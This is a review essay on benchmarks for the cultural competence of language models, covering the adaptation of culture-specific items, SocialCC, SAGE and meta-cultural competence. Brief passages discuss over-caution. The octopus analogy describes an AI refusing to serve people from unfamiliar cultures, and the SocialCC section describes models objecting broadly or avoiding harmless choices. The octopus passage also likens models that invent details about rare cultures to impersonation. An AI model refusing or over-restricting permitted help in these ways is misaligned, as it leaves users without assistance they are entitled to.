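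Closer matches exist, though they are more local. In eastern Saudi Arabia and nearby Gulf countries, children celebrate Gargee'an in the middle of Ramadan. They go from door to door in traditional clothes, singing and collecting sweets. In West Bengal, many Hindus light fourteen lamps on Bhoot Chaturdashi, the night before Kali Puja, to keep spirits away. A model that suggested either would probably have lost points, even though its answer would have been a better equivalent in some respects than the reference answer. But Gargee'an wouldn't suit readers in Morocco, which may be why the Arabic annotators wrote "Eid or Ramadan celebration". That phrase suits more readers, but people wouldn't use it to talk about their own house.

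Keeping "Halloween" is often better than any of these, unless the adapter moves the whole story to Dhaka and can choose the festival along with everything else in it.

### Adapting datasets

Researchers who build tests for language models often have a good reason to move the whole story to another culture. Many of these tests are first written in English, and translating them is much cheaper than writing new ones. Hershcovich and colleagues warn that American culture remains in the translated tests. In one of their examples, Colt has no children and Finley has four, so Finley is more likely to go trick-or-treating. A Korean model could be fluent in Korean and still fail the translated question because it doesn't know the custom.

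In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used adaptation to avoid this. They started with 345 English stories about moral dilemmas, each paired with characters who hold different values, and wanted versions for Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish speakers. Qwen3-32B wrote the first draft. They chose it over GPT-4o because GPT-4o mostly translated the stories and left the American items in place.

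The instructions were to replace named people and organisations, change events that could only happen in America, and keep the values that make the decision hard. The model was also to prefer ordinary names to famous ones, because a story about a real person has to be true. For example, a Korean version couldn't describe the professional gamer Faker as a singer.

Native speakers then revised the stories with a checklist that included Newmark's five categories as well as idioms, currencies and units of measurement. They also used it to check whether the situation could happen in their culture. A Korean reviewer could replace Amazon with Naver or Kakao, two large Korean technology companies. Lee and colleagues didn't calculate how much reviewers agreed because several replacements could be equally good, the same reason Kabir and colleagues gave. Lee and colleagues also translated each story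 back into English, looked for items that were still American, and discussed these with the reviewers.

This is a good use of an imperfect adapter. The model produces a full draft quickly, and a reviewer can fix a bad choice before it does any harm. No program has to decide whether Naver or Kakao is the right answer. But the method takes work from native speakers in every language, and the finished stories don't show how well Qwen3-32B would have done on its own.

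Lee and colleagues dropped stories that were irrelevant to a culture or that the model had adapted badly, leaving 330 of the 345 in Malay but only 264 in Chinese. The dropped stories are probably not a random sample, since a dilemma that depends on American law or politics is harder to adapt. The remaining versions also differ in their details, so a model that scores lower in Hindi than in Korean may reason worse in Hindi or may have been given harder stories.

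## Does handling items show competence or only knowledge?

A model that replaces Amazon with Naver in a Korean story may have worked out what the company does in the plot, or may just have learned that Naver is a large Korean technology company, which a quiz could test. The finished story looks the same either way. Kabir and colleagues think their three tasks test more than such facts, because a model has to interpret cultural cues, judge what is appropriate and justify its decisions. Whether they are right depends partly on what "competence" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

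### What researchers mean by competence

Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, complain that papers on language models use "cultural awareness", "cultural sensitivity" and "cultural competence" interchangeably, sometimes within a single paper. To sort out the terms, they turned to research on intercultural communication, which studies how people from different cultures deal with each other. They drew on three well-known models:

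- Milton Bennett's model (1986) describes six stages in how people experience cultural difference. People at the first stage don't recognise it, and people at the last have made several cultural perspectives part of who they are.
- Cultural intelligence, which Christopher Earley and Soon Ang proposed in 2003, combines motivation, knowledge of norms, the ability to monitor and adjust one's own thinking, and the ability to change how one speaks and behaves.
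- Darla Deardorff's model (2006) defines intercultural competence as "the ability to communicate effectively and appropriately in intercultural situations", using one's knowledge, skills and attitudes.

These models describe people, including their motives and feelings. Nejadgholi and colleagues kept only what an observer could see in a language model's output, which left three levels. Awareness means having accurate information about a culture. Sensitivity means presenting it respectfully, without treating one's own culture as the norm. Competence means adapting as a conversation develops and new cultural cues appear.

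For example, a pupil asks a school chatbot why some communities prefer spiritual healing to clinical treatment. An aware chatbot describes the practices correctly, and a sensitive one does so without moralising. The pupil then says that her own community relies on herbal remedies and that some people there feel dismissed by modern medicine. A competent chatbot adjusts its tone and explanation in response.

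On this definition, researchers can test competence only over several turns of conversation, so no score from XCR-Bench could show it. That seems too strict for translation. Someone who prepares a brochure for Spanish tourists may never talk to them and can still do the job competently. Deardorff's definition covers this case, since the brochure can communicate well or badly. The broader sense of competence, acting suitably in or between cultures with or without a conversation, is more useful for translation.

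"Awareness" is the most confusing of these words. Nejadgholi and colleagues use it to mean roughly knowledge. In *SocialCC*, Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025) use it to mean noticing that something may cause a cultural conflict. In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, Bhatt and Diaz (2024) use it to mean understanding one's own position and attitudes, and they don't apply it to models.

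Other researchers have chosen new terms for abilities that require a system to use cultural facts as well as have them. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) defines cultural reasoning as the capacity to choose and justify an interpretation or action according to a culture's norms. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) divides cultural intelligence into sensing, scoping and fluency, or roughly, detecting that culture matters in an exchange, working out which culture matters and how, and responding well.

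### The argument from items

The case for testing competence with culture-specific items can be set out like this:

1. A model can pass a quiz on cultural facts by recalling them.
2. To find an item, a model must compare what the text takes for granted with what the reader knows.
3. To adapt an item, it must judge what the item does in the text, what fits the context and what the new readers would find acceptable.
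4. So a model that finds and adapts items well has shown more than knowledge.

The safest claim is that recall is enough to answer an ordinary quiz. The question "On which hand do Americans wear a wedding ring?" specifies exactly which fact the model needs. A harder quiz, perhaps one with a story about a guest who offends his host, might require more than recall.

A quiz can also underestimate knowledge. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, cites evidence that open-ended questions can lead to different conclusions from multiple-choice ones. A fixed set of answers can't capture partial knowledge or a plausible answer the researchers didn't think of.

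### Does finding an item require a comparison?

In XCR-Bench, models mark terms that are specific to American or British culture and "salient for cross-cultural communication". The task doesn't specify a reader, so a model can mark "Halloween" because it has learned that Halloween is American, without considering whether a reader in Dhaka would know the term.

Kabir and colleagues use the same answer key for every foreign reader, although a reader in Dublin, for example, needs no help with Halloween. They could reply that "salient" implies a foreign reader, but the word doesn't specify which one. The Goodreads study came closer to testing a comparison because it gave the model a description of the reader.

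Even with a named reader, the comparison may depend on just two recalled facts, that Americans celebrate Halloween and that most people in Dhaka don't. To use them, the model has to see that they matter together. Knowing when a fact matters is part of competence, and a quiz that tested each fact separately wouldn't measure it.

An identification task reveals that the text contains culture-specific items, so it doesn't fully test whether a model would notice them unprompted. A better test would give the model a letter that mentions Halloween and the monsoon and, without mentioning culture, ask it to rewrite the letter for a reader in Dhaka and then for one in Dublin. If the model explained only Halloween to the Dhaka reader and only the monsoon to the Dublin reader, this would be hard to account for unless it was comparing each item with what the reader was likely to know.

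### Does adapting an item require judgement?

A model can memorise a substitution, such as cricket for baseball, as easily as a fact. But a memorised swap tends to fail when the surrounding text depends on the item. In the *Friends* scene with the Chanukah candles, for example, changing the festival to Diwali spoiled the joke. Swaps work much more easily in single sentences, and almost any festival that people decorate for would fit in the Halloween one.

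XCR-Bench contains the beginnings of a stricter test in its two sentences about jeans. When the jeans are worn with a white T-shirt, they can stay jeans in almost any target culture, but when they are worn to the office on a Friday, they may need replacing with whatever counts as relaxed office clothing there. A model with one memorised answer for "jeans" would treat both sentences alike, so a benchmark made of such sentence pairs could separate memory from judgement fairly well.

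Another solution is to give the model the facts. *CultureForest* (2026) bases each of its questions on a small set of stated cultural norms and tests whether models can use them to work out how to behave. Researchers could do the same with items. They could invent a people, so that no training text would contain the right pairing, then describe their festivals in a paragraph and ask the model to adapt the Halloween sentence for them.

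It is also hard to tell whether a model is judging what readers would accept or following a rule. A model that had learned never to put dating apps in a text for Arabs would match a "Non-transferable" reference answer every time. Nejadgholi and colleagues similarly warn that the statement that Japanese workplaces value formality is accurate but becomes a stereotype if the model presents it as a rule for every workplace.

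The last objection is that a model can't be faulted for translating closely if it isn't told the purpose of the translation, since a close translation is the right choice for a contract or a witness statement. The models that Yuan and colleagues tested seemed to translate closely by default, which is sensible. XCR-Bench tells models to adapt without stating a purpose. This is a little odd, because Kabir and colleagues cite skopos theory, which centres on purpose, to support how they labelled the items.

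A competent translator can often guess a translation's purpose from the text. When she can't, she asks the client, but a test with one turn and one reference answer gives no credit for asking.

The conclusion is therefore too strong for XCR-Bench. A high score would show that a model knows many items and can usually fit a replacement into a short sentence. It wouldn't show much about whether the model had considered the reader. It also wouldn't show that the model could justify its decisions, because the scores depend only on the words that the model marks or writes. The argument would be much stronger for a test in which the model was given a whole scene, a reader and a purpose, but wasn't told that the scene contained an item.

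Memorisation matters here because people use benchmark scores to predict how a model will do with other texts and other readers, where the memorised answers may not help. It isn't a fault in itself, since experienced translators also know hundreds of substitutions by heart.

### The octopus and the third pair of friends

Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that testing models on one known culture after another is the wrong approach. (Saha and Pandey also worked on the Goodreads study.) They count any group with its own way of life as a culture, even dog lovers in Albuquerque. Such groups are endless and keep changing, and most people belong to at least one that is rare in the training data. A good benchmark score shows that a model knows the cultures in the benchmark, but not that it could deal with a new one. They call this ability to deal with new cultures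 meta-cultural competence.

They make the case by extending a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. In the original, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and listens to two people exchanging messages. It learns the patterns well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. But it has no idea what the words refer to, so it is no use when the other person asks for help with a bear. The new version has more people in it:

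1. A storm strands two pairs of friends. A1 and A2 end up on one island, and their friends B1 and B2 on another. They find a telegraph, which only one pair can use at a time. Each pair has its own shared past and its own way of talking.
2. The octopus listens in. It doesn't understand anything, but it learns the two pairs' conversations as two different patterns.
3. It cuts the cable and answers A1 and A2 itself, posing as their friends. They don't notice.
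4. Another shipwreck strands A3 on the first island and A3's friend B3 on the second. A2 sends a message asking whether B3 is there, because A3 would like to talk.

The octopus has never heard A3 and B3 talk to each other. Saha and colleagues consider four things it could do.

It could protect itself by saying that B3 isn't there, but it doesn't understand enough to see why. An AI system that did the same would be refusing to serve people from unfamiliar cultures.

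More likely, it would pose as B3 using the patterns it already has. A3 would soon find B3 strange and might blame the shipwreck. But if more pairs arrived and had the same experience, the islanders would eventually realise something was wrong with the cable. Saha and colleagues compare this to language models making up more about cultures that are rare in their training data.

The octopus could also switch between answering and listening at fixed intervals. Saha and colleagues compare this to developers training models further on collections of cultural data. This helps, but new people don't arrive at fixed intervals.

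The best option is to notice that the pattern has changed, keep the conversation going while listening, and learn the new pattern from a few examples. Saha and colleagues derive two abilities from this, using terms from Sharifian's work on communication between cultures. Variational awareness is a model's ability to recognize how much a practice varies, even when it lacks the details. Explication and negotiation is the whole system's ability to state its assumptions about the user's culture, identify gaps in its information, and fill them with as few questions as possible.

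The octopus thought experiment makes new cultures look harder to handle than they are. Much of what A3 and B3 share is private, like a nickname or an old quarrel, and no cultural skill could reveal it. A real culture that is new to a model usually has a lot in common with cultures the model knows. The octopus is also trying not to get caught, while a chatbot can admit that it doesn't know. Saha and colleagues derive the abilities they recommend from the octopus's behaviour, but those abilities involve less deception.

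### Measuring whether a model knows that customs vary

Saha and colleagues illustrate variational awareness with driving. If a user asks which side of the road people drive on, without naming a country, a model should be uncertain. If the user names Kenya, it should become confident. They measure uncertainty with entropy, which for answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

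About two thirds of countries drive on the right, so a model that gave "right" a probability of 2/3 and "left" 1/3 would have an entropy of 0.92. If it gave "left" 95% for Kenya, the entropy would fall by 0.63, to 0.29. The measure of awareness is the average fall over all the countries.

They tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, with 25 questions about everyday customs. They asked each question first without naming a country and then for China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty for only 24% of the questions about Iran, 40% for China and Kenya, and 48% for India and the United States. The model's accuracy was lowest for the United States, at 36%, although its awareness result there was one of the best. Awareness and accuracy therefore didn't go together, though five countries are too few to show much.

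The measure should be read alongside accuracy, as it is here, because confident answers score higher whether or not they are right. A model that was wrongly 95% sure that Kenyans drive on the right would get the same 0.63.

Saha and colleagues briefly mention an opposing view, that we should accept that models will always lack meta-cultural competence and give them as much knowledge as is practical. They call this short-sighted because it won't scale. But giving models knowledge doesn't really compete with building competence. A model needs some knowledge to ask a useful question about a user's festival, such as that some festivals involve fasting and others involve alcohol. For well-documented cultures, using that knowledge is also quicker than asking the user. Nejadgholi and colleagues see meta-cultural competence as a long-term goal that leaves open what researchers should measure now.

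Culture-specific items could be used to measure part of a model's cultural competence. When a model is asked in XCR-Bench for an "Arabic" adaptation of Halloween, a good reply might be to ask whether the readers are in the Gulf, where children have Gargee'an, or in Morocco, where they don't. A test could supply the answer and score the model's next response.

### Stories for 193 nationalities

Other researchers have looked for competence without using items. Bhatt and Diaz distinguished intrinsic evaluation, which tests a model's knowledge in isolation, from extrinsic evaluation, which tests whether that knowledge shows in tasks users ask for. Kabir and colleagues cite this distinction with approval. However, few users ask a chatbot to mark the culture-specific items in a sentence.

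Bhatt and Diaz asked six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, to explain 345 topics and write children's stories on 35 more. Each request named one of 193 nationalities, as in "Write a children's story about honesty for a Japanese kid in English". The models wrote more than 3.6 million explanations and 370,000 stories.

The texts varied more between nationalities than between repeated answers for the same one, so the models were responding to the country. Explanations of politics mentioned the Lok Sabha for Indians and the Bundestag for Germans. In one American story a boy named Tommy found an apple, and in an Indian one a boy named Raj played near a mango tree.

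Unlike XCR-Bench, this shows whether a model brings in cultural details that nobody asked for, but it doesn't show whether those details are good. Bhatt and Diaz didn't check the facts or carry out a full human evaluation. They point out that the names tend to come from each country's ethnic majority, so an Indian child called Fatima might only get stories about heroes with names like Raj. They also cite a study in which people had mixed feelings about automatic email replies that adapted to their identity.

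Bhatt and Diaz then tested whether models wrote similar texts for countries whose values were similar in two large international surveys. The correlations were weak, slightly positive with one survey and mostly slightly negative with the other. They conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic measures of competence don't correlate. This goes beyond their evidence, because they compared the models' texts with surveys of people and never tested what the models knew about those people's values. Their similarity measure also counted shared words, so stories for two neighbouring countries could look different just because the names of people and towns differed.

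### A deadline on King's Day

SocialCC puts the model in a conversation where a cultural problem comes up while it is doing something else. Wu and colleagues wrote 3,060 scenarios covering 60 countries. They took customs and public holidays from Cultural Atlas, and values from 24 World Values Survey questions, using only countries where more than 80% of people had agreed.

In one scenario the model plays Sasha, a Moroccan programmer who has to agree a work schedule with Jim, a colleague from Thailand. They work with Mary, who is Dutch, and the project is due at the end of April. Another model plays Jim and has instructions to cause trouble:

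1. Jim suggests working overtime from 25 to 28 April. Sasha gets a point for awareness if she notices that this includes 27 April, when the Dutch celebrate King's Day.
2. Jim mentions that 27 April is a special day and asks whether everyone will be comfortable working then. Sasha gets a point for knowledge if she can say what the day is.
3. Jim proposes that everyone work overtime on the holiday anyway. Sasha gets a point for recognising that the Dutch value their leisure time, and up to 3 for her behaviour.

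A behaviour score of 3 means that Sasha agreed a schedule without causing a cultural conflict. She gets 2 for avoiding the conflict but failing to agree a schedule, 1 for the reverse, and 0 for failing at both. These are the results for five of the 14 models:

| Model | Awareness | Knowledge of customs | Knowledge of values | Behaviour (0–3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 2.16 |
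| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 2.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 1.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1.96 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 1.69 |

GPT-4o had the most knowledge of customs but detected far fewer conflicts than GPT-4.1 or Llama-3.1-70B. This is good evidence that knowing a fact and recognizing that it matters are different abilities, a distinction the argument from items depends on. The models nearly always agreed on a schedule or otherwise reached the goal of the conversation. GPT-4.1 scored 3 in 58% of its conversations and 1 in 42%, so the usual failure was to reach the goal in a way that disadvantaged someone else.

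Item tests would miss this kind of failure. Everyone understands "27 April", and the person the date matters to isn't in the conversation. The date wouldn't appear on any list of culture-specific items, although it fits Franco Aixelá's relative definition quite well.

The awareness scores may be too high, though. Wu and colleagues built every scenario around a possible conflict, so a model that objected to everything would score well. They also describe models that linked chrysanthemums with death in China but not with mourning in the Netherlands, and still avoided giving them to a Dutch person. Wu and colleagues regard such caution as a higher level of competence. They may be right, but the same habit would rule out many suitable gifts.

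The scoring of values has a different problem. Even if 80% of Dutch people care a lot about leisure, Mary may not, and the obvious thing is to ask her. But a model gets the points for knowledge by stating what the Dutch value. GPT-4o judged all the conversations, including its own, and agreed with human labels more than 88% of the time on a sample of 450.

Newer models would probably do better than these, but realistic tasks were still hard in 2026. The best model scored 44.48% on *CulturALL* (2026), a set of 2,610 tasks from 51 regions that require reasoning about a situation instead of recalling trivia. Bagheri Nezhad also cites a study in which models browsing the live web showed much weaker cultural awareness than in simpler tests.

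### Questions that don't name the concept

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, tried to find out why models fail in such situations. Their test, SAGE, has 4,530 questions in Chinese and Spanish, built around 210 concepts. One concept is the Chinese *yuan*, roughly the bond that brings people together. They say a model shouldn't simply equate it with the Spanish *destino* (destiny). The questions place a concept in one of 15 settings, such as a wedding or a film discussion, without naming the concept. Many of the wrong answers are typical misunderstandings, such as assuming that a symbol means the same everywhere.

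An item test gives the model a word to work on. In SAGE the model has to recognise an idea from how people behave, which is closer to what happens when someone misreads a foreign guest.

Guo and colleagues asked the questions with no help, with a one-sentence definition of the concept, and with a detailed explanation of how the cultures differ:

| Model and language | No help | Definition | Detailed explanation |
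| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o, Spanish | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Chinese | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Spanish | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

These figures need some caution. The paper's text gives GPT-4o's best Spanish score as 0.86, not 0.81. Without help, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B score within 0.02 of each other in all nine categories and both languages, which is strange for models from different companies. The weakest model scores 0.04 in Chinese, although guessing on the true-or-false questions and getting all the others wrong would give about 0.10. Guo and colleagues count a missing answer as wrong, so some of the low scores may come from models that didn't answer properly.

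The gains from the explanations suggest that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can apply a cultural concept once it is explained. Guo and colleagues conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to retrieve and apply it, much like the knowledge-application gap in translation. The results don't show this, because the explanations supplied the knowledge, and a model that had never heard of *yuan* could have improved just as much.

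A fairer test of their conclusion would name the concept without explaining it. The name should help a model that had learned what *yuan* means but hadn't identified it in the scene, and would do little for one that hadn't learned the word.

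## Can a culture be measured by its items?

SAGE leaves its concepts unnamed, but many tests of how models handle culture use culture-specific items because they are convenient to measure. A researcher can mark an item in a text, sort it into a category, count how often models keep or replace it, and repeat the count in another language, which would be much harder to do with a value such as respect for older people. Items also tie a score to something a reader would notice. Yuan and colleagues told their LLM judge to act as a reader of the target language, and a real reader could check its judgments by saying which words puzzled her.

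### What counting can show

In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) tracked what happens to names, foods, currencies and other details when models adapt school maths problems. They gave 60 English problems to Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for versions in seven languages of India, Pakistan and Italy. The problems contained 309 such details, which made 6,489 cases across the three models and seven languages. In each case, they labelled the detail as kept, localised, made more general, changed in type or missing.

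In one problem the tooth fairy pays Sharon for her teeth. Claude's Sicilian version changes Sharon to Carmela and dollars to euros but keeps the fairy. In some Italian families a mouse brings the money instead, but a teacher might not object to any of these choices.

Other results are visible only in the totals, so a teacher who reads one problem at a time would miss them. In all 21 combinations of model and language, the replacements were less varied than the originals. Suchdev and Lovato measured variety with entropy. If four names appear equally often, their entropy is 2, and if a model changes three of them to Carmela, the entropy falls to 0.81. Suchdev and Lovato may have overestimated the loss, because they compared the English originals with replacements that Google Translate had translated back into English, which can turn different words into the same one.

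The three models chose the same replacement in only 33.5% of cases. Suchdev and Lovato conclude that the choice of model shapes the cultural world that pupils see. That is probably true, but each model adapted each problem only once, at a setting that encourages variation, so some of the disagreement might also appear between two attempts by the same model.

They report, as one of their main findings, that models gave Bengali-speaking pupils in India the Bangladeshi currency, the taka. But Bengali speakers in India also call the rupee *taka*, and the word is on Indian banknotes. Unless the models also used the Bangladeshi currency sign, it may be wrong to count this as a mistake. Neither of the two people who labelled the data knew Bengali, though they asked colleagues about ambiguous cases. They agreed more on Bengali than on any other language, with a kappa of 0.91, but they could both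 have misunderstood an item and still given it the same label.

### Culture as something people do

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, object to treating culture as a collection of facts at all. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, which studies how people use language to place themselves and others socially, and take five principles from the linguists Mary Bucholtz and Kira Hall:

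- Emergence: people create identities by interacting, and don't just bring them along.
- Positionality: a person has identities at several levels, from a nationality to a role in one conversation.
- Indexicality: words, clothes and gestures gain social meaning by pointing to groups or attitudes.
- Relationality: an identity has meaning only in relation to other identities.
- Partialness: every account of an identity is incomplete and depends on who gives it.

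They illustrate emergence with two Latina high school students from rival gangs. Lupe asks Patricia in Spanish what she is looking at. Patricia replies, mostly in English, that Lupe's Spanish isn't good enough for that. By speaking Spanish, Lupe is claiming to be Mexican, and Patricia rejects the claim. No list of Mexican items would include any of these words. But translating the scene into Spanish for readers in Madrid would be a serious problem, because the switch between languages disappears when both girls speak Spanish.

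Their case study is about programs that collect cultural facts from the web, usually in the form "in this group, people widely accept this belief". Someone who asks for a "pop" instead of a "soda" is showing a sign that she comes from the American Midwest. Knowing that Midwesterners say "pop" is a different piece of cultural knowledge, which people elsewhere also have and repeat. A program that searches for statements about Midwesterners will collect this knowledge about how they speak.

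Zhou and colleagues conclude that such programs can learn only stereotypes. They use "stereotype" as the linguist William Labov did, for ways of speaking that people comment on. A stereotype can persist after the facts behind it change. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and fond of sport. That image grew out of the city's immigrant working class, but many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

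This criticism applies directly to XCR-Bench, because one of its two sources, CANDLE, is among the collections that Zhou and colleagues cite. The benchmark's sentences often have the same fault. For example, one describes "cheers" as "a casual British thanks".

A stereotype in Labov's sense can be true, however, so "only stereotypes" is easy to misread. The more serious problem is that these collections leave out whatever nobody comments on. That problem comes from where the items were found rather than from using items at all. Researchers can avoid much of it by taking items from ordinary texts and letting readers mark them. The Goodreads reviewer who called himself a "topper", for example, used the word without trying to explain Indian English to anyone.

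Zhou and colleagues also object that culture changes while benchmarks stay the same. In their survey of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024, 12% listed this among their own limitations. One reply is to recalculate an item's cultural specificity for each new purpose, which users of *Conceptual Cultural Index* can do by changing the comparison cultures. With one model adapted to Japanese, the median score of typically Japanese sentences was 0.93 when the comparison was with Brazil, France and the United States. It fell to 0.33 when China and South Korea replaced Brazil and France. The fall was much smaller with some other models, so the scores depend on the model as well as the cultures compared. Each model's estimates also come from its training text, which goes out of date.

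### Calling it localisation

Zhou and colleagues suggest that much of this research should aim at localisation instead of cultural competence. Localisation means fitting a particular product to particular users. Companies were localising software long before machine translation worked well. A shopping program can follow a user's religious rules about food without understanding the religion.

The new name would require developers to say what the product is for and who will use it. A product's purpose and users can change which differences matter and what counts as good behaviour. For a health chatbot, how much patients know about medicine may matter more than their nationality. A recipe app should probably offer local ingredients, while a health chatbot that guesses at a patient's beliefs may offend her.

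I think this is the right description of most item-based tests. Replacing Halloween for readers in Dhaka is localisation, and translators have long said that the choice depends on the reader and the purpose. Localisation is still difficult to do well. The adapted *Friends* scene with the Diwali candles, for example, lost the joke.

### Norms that aren't a span of words

Many norms and values never appear as a word or phrase that someone could mark. Kabir and colleagues tried to capture them by combining Newmark's categories with Hall's three levels of culture, but their examples show how difficult this is.

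One "invisible" sentence says that a woman "demonstrates self-reliance by managing projects independently". The item, "self-reliance", names the value, and the rest of the sentence explains it. A model could mark it because it is the only abstract noun in the sentence. The same value would be harder to recognise in a man who insists on carrying his own shopping just after an operation.

The sentence about punctuality also names its norm. Without the explanation at the end, it would read "He made sure to arrive 10 minutes early for the meeting," which still reflects the norm but no longer contains the item.

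In another example, a man "steered conversation away from gun laws" to keep a dinner pleasant. The benchmark marks "gun laws" as the item, but the words "steered conversation away" express the norm that guests avoid subjects likely to start an argument. A model that marked those words instead would score zero on the exact measure. The benchmark also has only six sentences about time, and no model earned more than a third of the available points for them on that measure.

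A defender of items could reply that a test doesn't have to contain everything it measures. A vocabulary test, for example, can predict how well a child reads. Someone who knows hundreds of British items has probably lived in Britain and picked up its manners as well.

Psychologists would call this a question of construct validity, or whether a score measures what it is named after. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) raises the question for NormAd, a benchmark about etiquette. Item-based tests are difficult to interpret because a language model can learn the items from text without living in the culture. Knowing the items may therefore be weaker evidence of a grasp of manners in a model than in a person.

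The evidence so far suggests that models handle items better than the less visible parts of a culture. In SocialCC, GPT-4o showed the most knowledge of customs of any model but missed many of the conflicts those customs caused. Suchdev and Lovato found that models replaced names, foods and currencies but kept the system of school grades, which also differs between countries.

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) tests for this. It finds the words that distinguish stories about different cultures, removes them, and measures how similar the remaining text is. If the stories are then nearly the same, the model has put local details into one standard plot. Most of the localisation was of this kind. The method uses items to test whether the stories differ in more than their items, which is a good answer to part of the objection.

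### What a broader list would include

*Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024) defines culture as the ideas, language and social practices that people develop by interacting within a society. It divides culture into ideational, linguistic and social elements. Newmark's five categories cover many of the ideational elements but few of the linguistic or social ones.

| Group | Element | Example | Newmark's categories |
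| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideational | Concepts | Schnitzel, Diwali | Covered |
| | Knowledge | Whether tofu pudding is normally sweet or salty | The dish, but not the expectation |
| | Values | Standards of beauty | Partly, under ideas |
| | Norms and morals | Obedience to parents | Partly, under customs |
| | Artefacts | Poems, memes | Covered, under artistic life |
| Linguistic | Dialects | African American English | Not covered |
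| | Styles, registers and genres | Slang, formality | Not covered |
| Social | Relationship | Whether a brother is older or younger | Not covered |
| | Context | A wedding, a history of colonisation, a gesture | Gestures only |
| | Communicative goals | Refusing without saying "no" | Not covered |
| | Demographics | Income, education | Not covered |

Newmark addressed some of these. He advised translators to consider the readers' education and the setting, but he didn't treat them as kinds of cultural word.

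That difference matters for testing. "Brother" is an everyday word in English, but a translator working into Chinese has to find out which brother is older before she can choose a word. The answer depends on the family, so labelling the word "brother" would not tell her. Similarly, "I'll think about it" may be a polite refusal or a real promise to think about it, depending on who says it to whom.

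Kabir and colleagues borrowed from this taxonomy but left out the linguistic group and turned social elements into topics. "Context", for example, became sports traditions, but a sentence about Little League games doesn't test whether a model understands how context changes meaning. Liu and colleagues surveyed 127 publications and found that linguistic and social elements were generally understudied, because most researchers relied on standard languages or national borders.

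### Countries, regions and stereotypes

Countries are convenient because much of the data comes sorted by country. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 36% of the papers used nationality to separate cultures. *CuBEs* (2026), a benchmark of model behaviour, still does this but warns that it may hide local differences.

Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, tested how much everyday life varies between regions of India. They asked 611 questions of 25 people, five from each of five regions, and counted a region as having an answer if at least four of its five people agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 of the questions, and they gave the same answer to 52 of these, or 39.4%. For instance, shops usually offer discounts at Diwali, but people in the east named Durga Puja as the time for discounts, and people in the south added Pongal, a harvest festival.

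Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that everyday knowledge in India is mostly regional. This seems likely, but their figures probably overstate it. Five people is a small sample, and another five from the same region might also have given different answers. The rule for agreement was also strict, and counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as a disagreement about festive clothes. Any two regions agreed on 60% to 68% of the questions both answered.

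The figures for individual subjects are much lower, with 22.6% agreement on traffic and 1.8% on festivals (about two of 109 questions). These figures seem to include questions that some regions had no answer to. Higher agreement on traffic still makes sense, since traffic laws, unlike festivals, are largely national.

When the question didn't name a region, the models chose answers from central and northern India 30% to 40% more often than expected. The Bengali adaptations similarly favoured West Bengal. The result also suggests that "an Indian audience", the target of the *Friends* study, is too broad a category for festivals and food.

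Dividing countries into regions doesn't fully solve the problem. In eastern India, the five participants reached agreement on only 54% of the 515 questions that Madhusudan and colleagues kept. Dividing people further by religion, class and age would eventually make the groups too small to test. It is better to choose the group to suit the item. A country is a sensible unit for currency, school grades and public holidays, but a poor one for wedding food.

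Lists of items also encourage stereotypes, because researchers choose items for being distinctive. *Conceptual Cultural Index* gives a low score to taking milk out of the refrigerator, since people do that in many countries. The low score is correct, but a test made only of high-scoring sentences would leave out the ordinary things people do in Japan. The study of AI-generated stories found offensive stereotypes for some regions. Its warning about harmless stereotypes is just as important, because they can make all the stories about a place alike.

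A model does need to know stereotypes to translate phrases like "all-American boy next door." But understanding a stereotype is different from producing one. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that people may want a program to understand their dialect without writing in it. XCR-Bench has no separate penalty for stereotyping, though Kabir and colleagues could have added one, as the *Friends* study did.

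### Four ways of framing culture

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 benchmarks and found four ways of framing culture. (Their table actually has 21 rows, and one of them, CoCo-LM, is a method for training language models and not a test of culture.) XCR-Bench isn't among them, but item-based tests would fit the scheme roughly like this:

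| Framing | What the benchmark looks for | Example from an item-based test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Facts, traditions and symbols | Filling a gap with "Hogmanay" |
| Preference | Shared values and attitudes | Judging that "dating app" is unsuitable for Arab readers |
| Dynamics | How people make meaning in a situation | Keeping a joke working in an adapted scene |
| Bias | Stereotypes and unfair treatment | Comparing how often a model chooses Puja and Eid |

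Most well-known benchmarks use the first two framings. Item-based tests also mainly test knowledge, although adaptation can involve the third framing when the model is given enough of the scene. This gives adaptation an advantage over surveys, which reduce a moral question to a number on a scale.

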